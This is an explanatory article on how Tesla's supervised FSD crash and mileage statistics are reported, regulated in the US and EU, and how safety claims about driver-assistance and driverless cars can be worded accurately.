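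Confidentiality is a better argument against publishing detailed data than against publishing totals. A map of every trip would threaten passengers' privacy, and miles by neighborhood could show rivals where business is good. An intermediary can reduce both risks. In PARTS, an American partnership, carmakers that account for nearly 70% of the market share their driver-assistance data through the nonprofit MITRE, which protects their identities and trade secrets. Fleet totals are much less sensitive, and Tesla announces its own whenever it reaches a milestone.

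The current order runs until April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it. The agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to ask for mileage data. NHTSA also declined to require independent checks, saying they would delay urgent reports. An annual audit of the mileage and crash totals would not delay those reports.

### How Europe has used supervised statistics

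European regulators are judging FSD (Supervised) only with a driver watching, so their approval doesn't mean the software is safe without one. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026. Nearly a dozen other countries, of which Italy is the most populous, had followed by late November, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval across the EU requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population.

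The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objected to the process within weeks. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe because one country had approved it. The concern about secrecy is fair, since Tesla asked to keep the safety file behind the approval sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). Tesla has published a dossier and crash figures, but outsiders can't check them against the safety file because they can't read it.

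The EU vote expected in October did not take place, and as of early December the EU had not decided. *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the committee's agenda for 6 October set aside just 25 minutes to continue the discussion. The next meeting was moved from 1 December to 15 December, and ETSC says a vote is possible then.

Meanwhile, Stan (2026) reported in October, in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, that Germany's transport minister publicly supported fast approval. Tesla also offered to rename the product Tesla Assisted Driving, which may discourage drivers from believing that the car can drive without them.

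Speed was one of the concerns that delayed the vote. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut from 50% to 10% the amount by which the software may exceed the speed limit. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, this lowers the maximum from 75 to 55 km/h. A car has 86% more kinetic energy at 75 km/h than at 55, so regulators had good reason to object without waiting for crash statistics.

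The change also makes the existing European crash figures less relevant. Tesla collected the data through August under the old margin, so they come from a system that could drive faster than the one member states are now considering. The new limit probably makes the system safer, but drivers may also use the system on different roads or switch it off when it seems too slow. Tesla should report crashes under the new limit separately.

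### Two versions of a safety claim

The first version below combines phrases that are common in this debate and cannot be defended. The second uses Tesla's published figures for 2025. Bold type marks the words that make the difference.

> **Self-driving** cars are **nine times safer** than **human drivers**, and **10 billion miles** prove it.

From January to October 2025, newer Teslas using FSD with a driver supervising had 45% fewer major collisions per mile on North American highways than manually driven Teslas with active safety features on. These figures are not adjusted for weather, traffic, or differences between the drivers and cars.

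"Self-driving" leaves out the supervisor, while "with a driver supervising" makes clear that the person and the software produced the result together. "Safer" could refer to anything from dented bumpers to deaths, so the second version names one type of crash and one type of road. A comparison with "human drivers" brings in older cars and a broader count of crashes, and comparing Teslas with Teslas avoids most of that problem. The first version sounds certain because it cites 10 billion miles, but that mileage doesn't correct a bad comparison.

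The second version would be even better with a margin of error. Tesla's figures imply about 144 major collisions on highways with FSD on, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 35% to 54%. The unadjusted differences could put it outside that range, and the last sentence of the claim is a warning about them.

Driver-assistance crash figures can't support a claim about driverless cars, which would need data from driverless miles. Waymo has enough of those miles to state that its cars had 82% fewer airbag crashes than its human benchmark over 271.3 million driverless miles on surface streets in five American metropolitan areas. That result doesn't justify the claim that "Waymo has proved that self-driving cars are safer than people", which leaves out the type of crash and the places, and extends Waymo's record to every other company.
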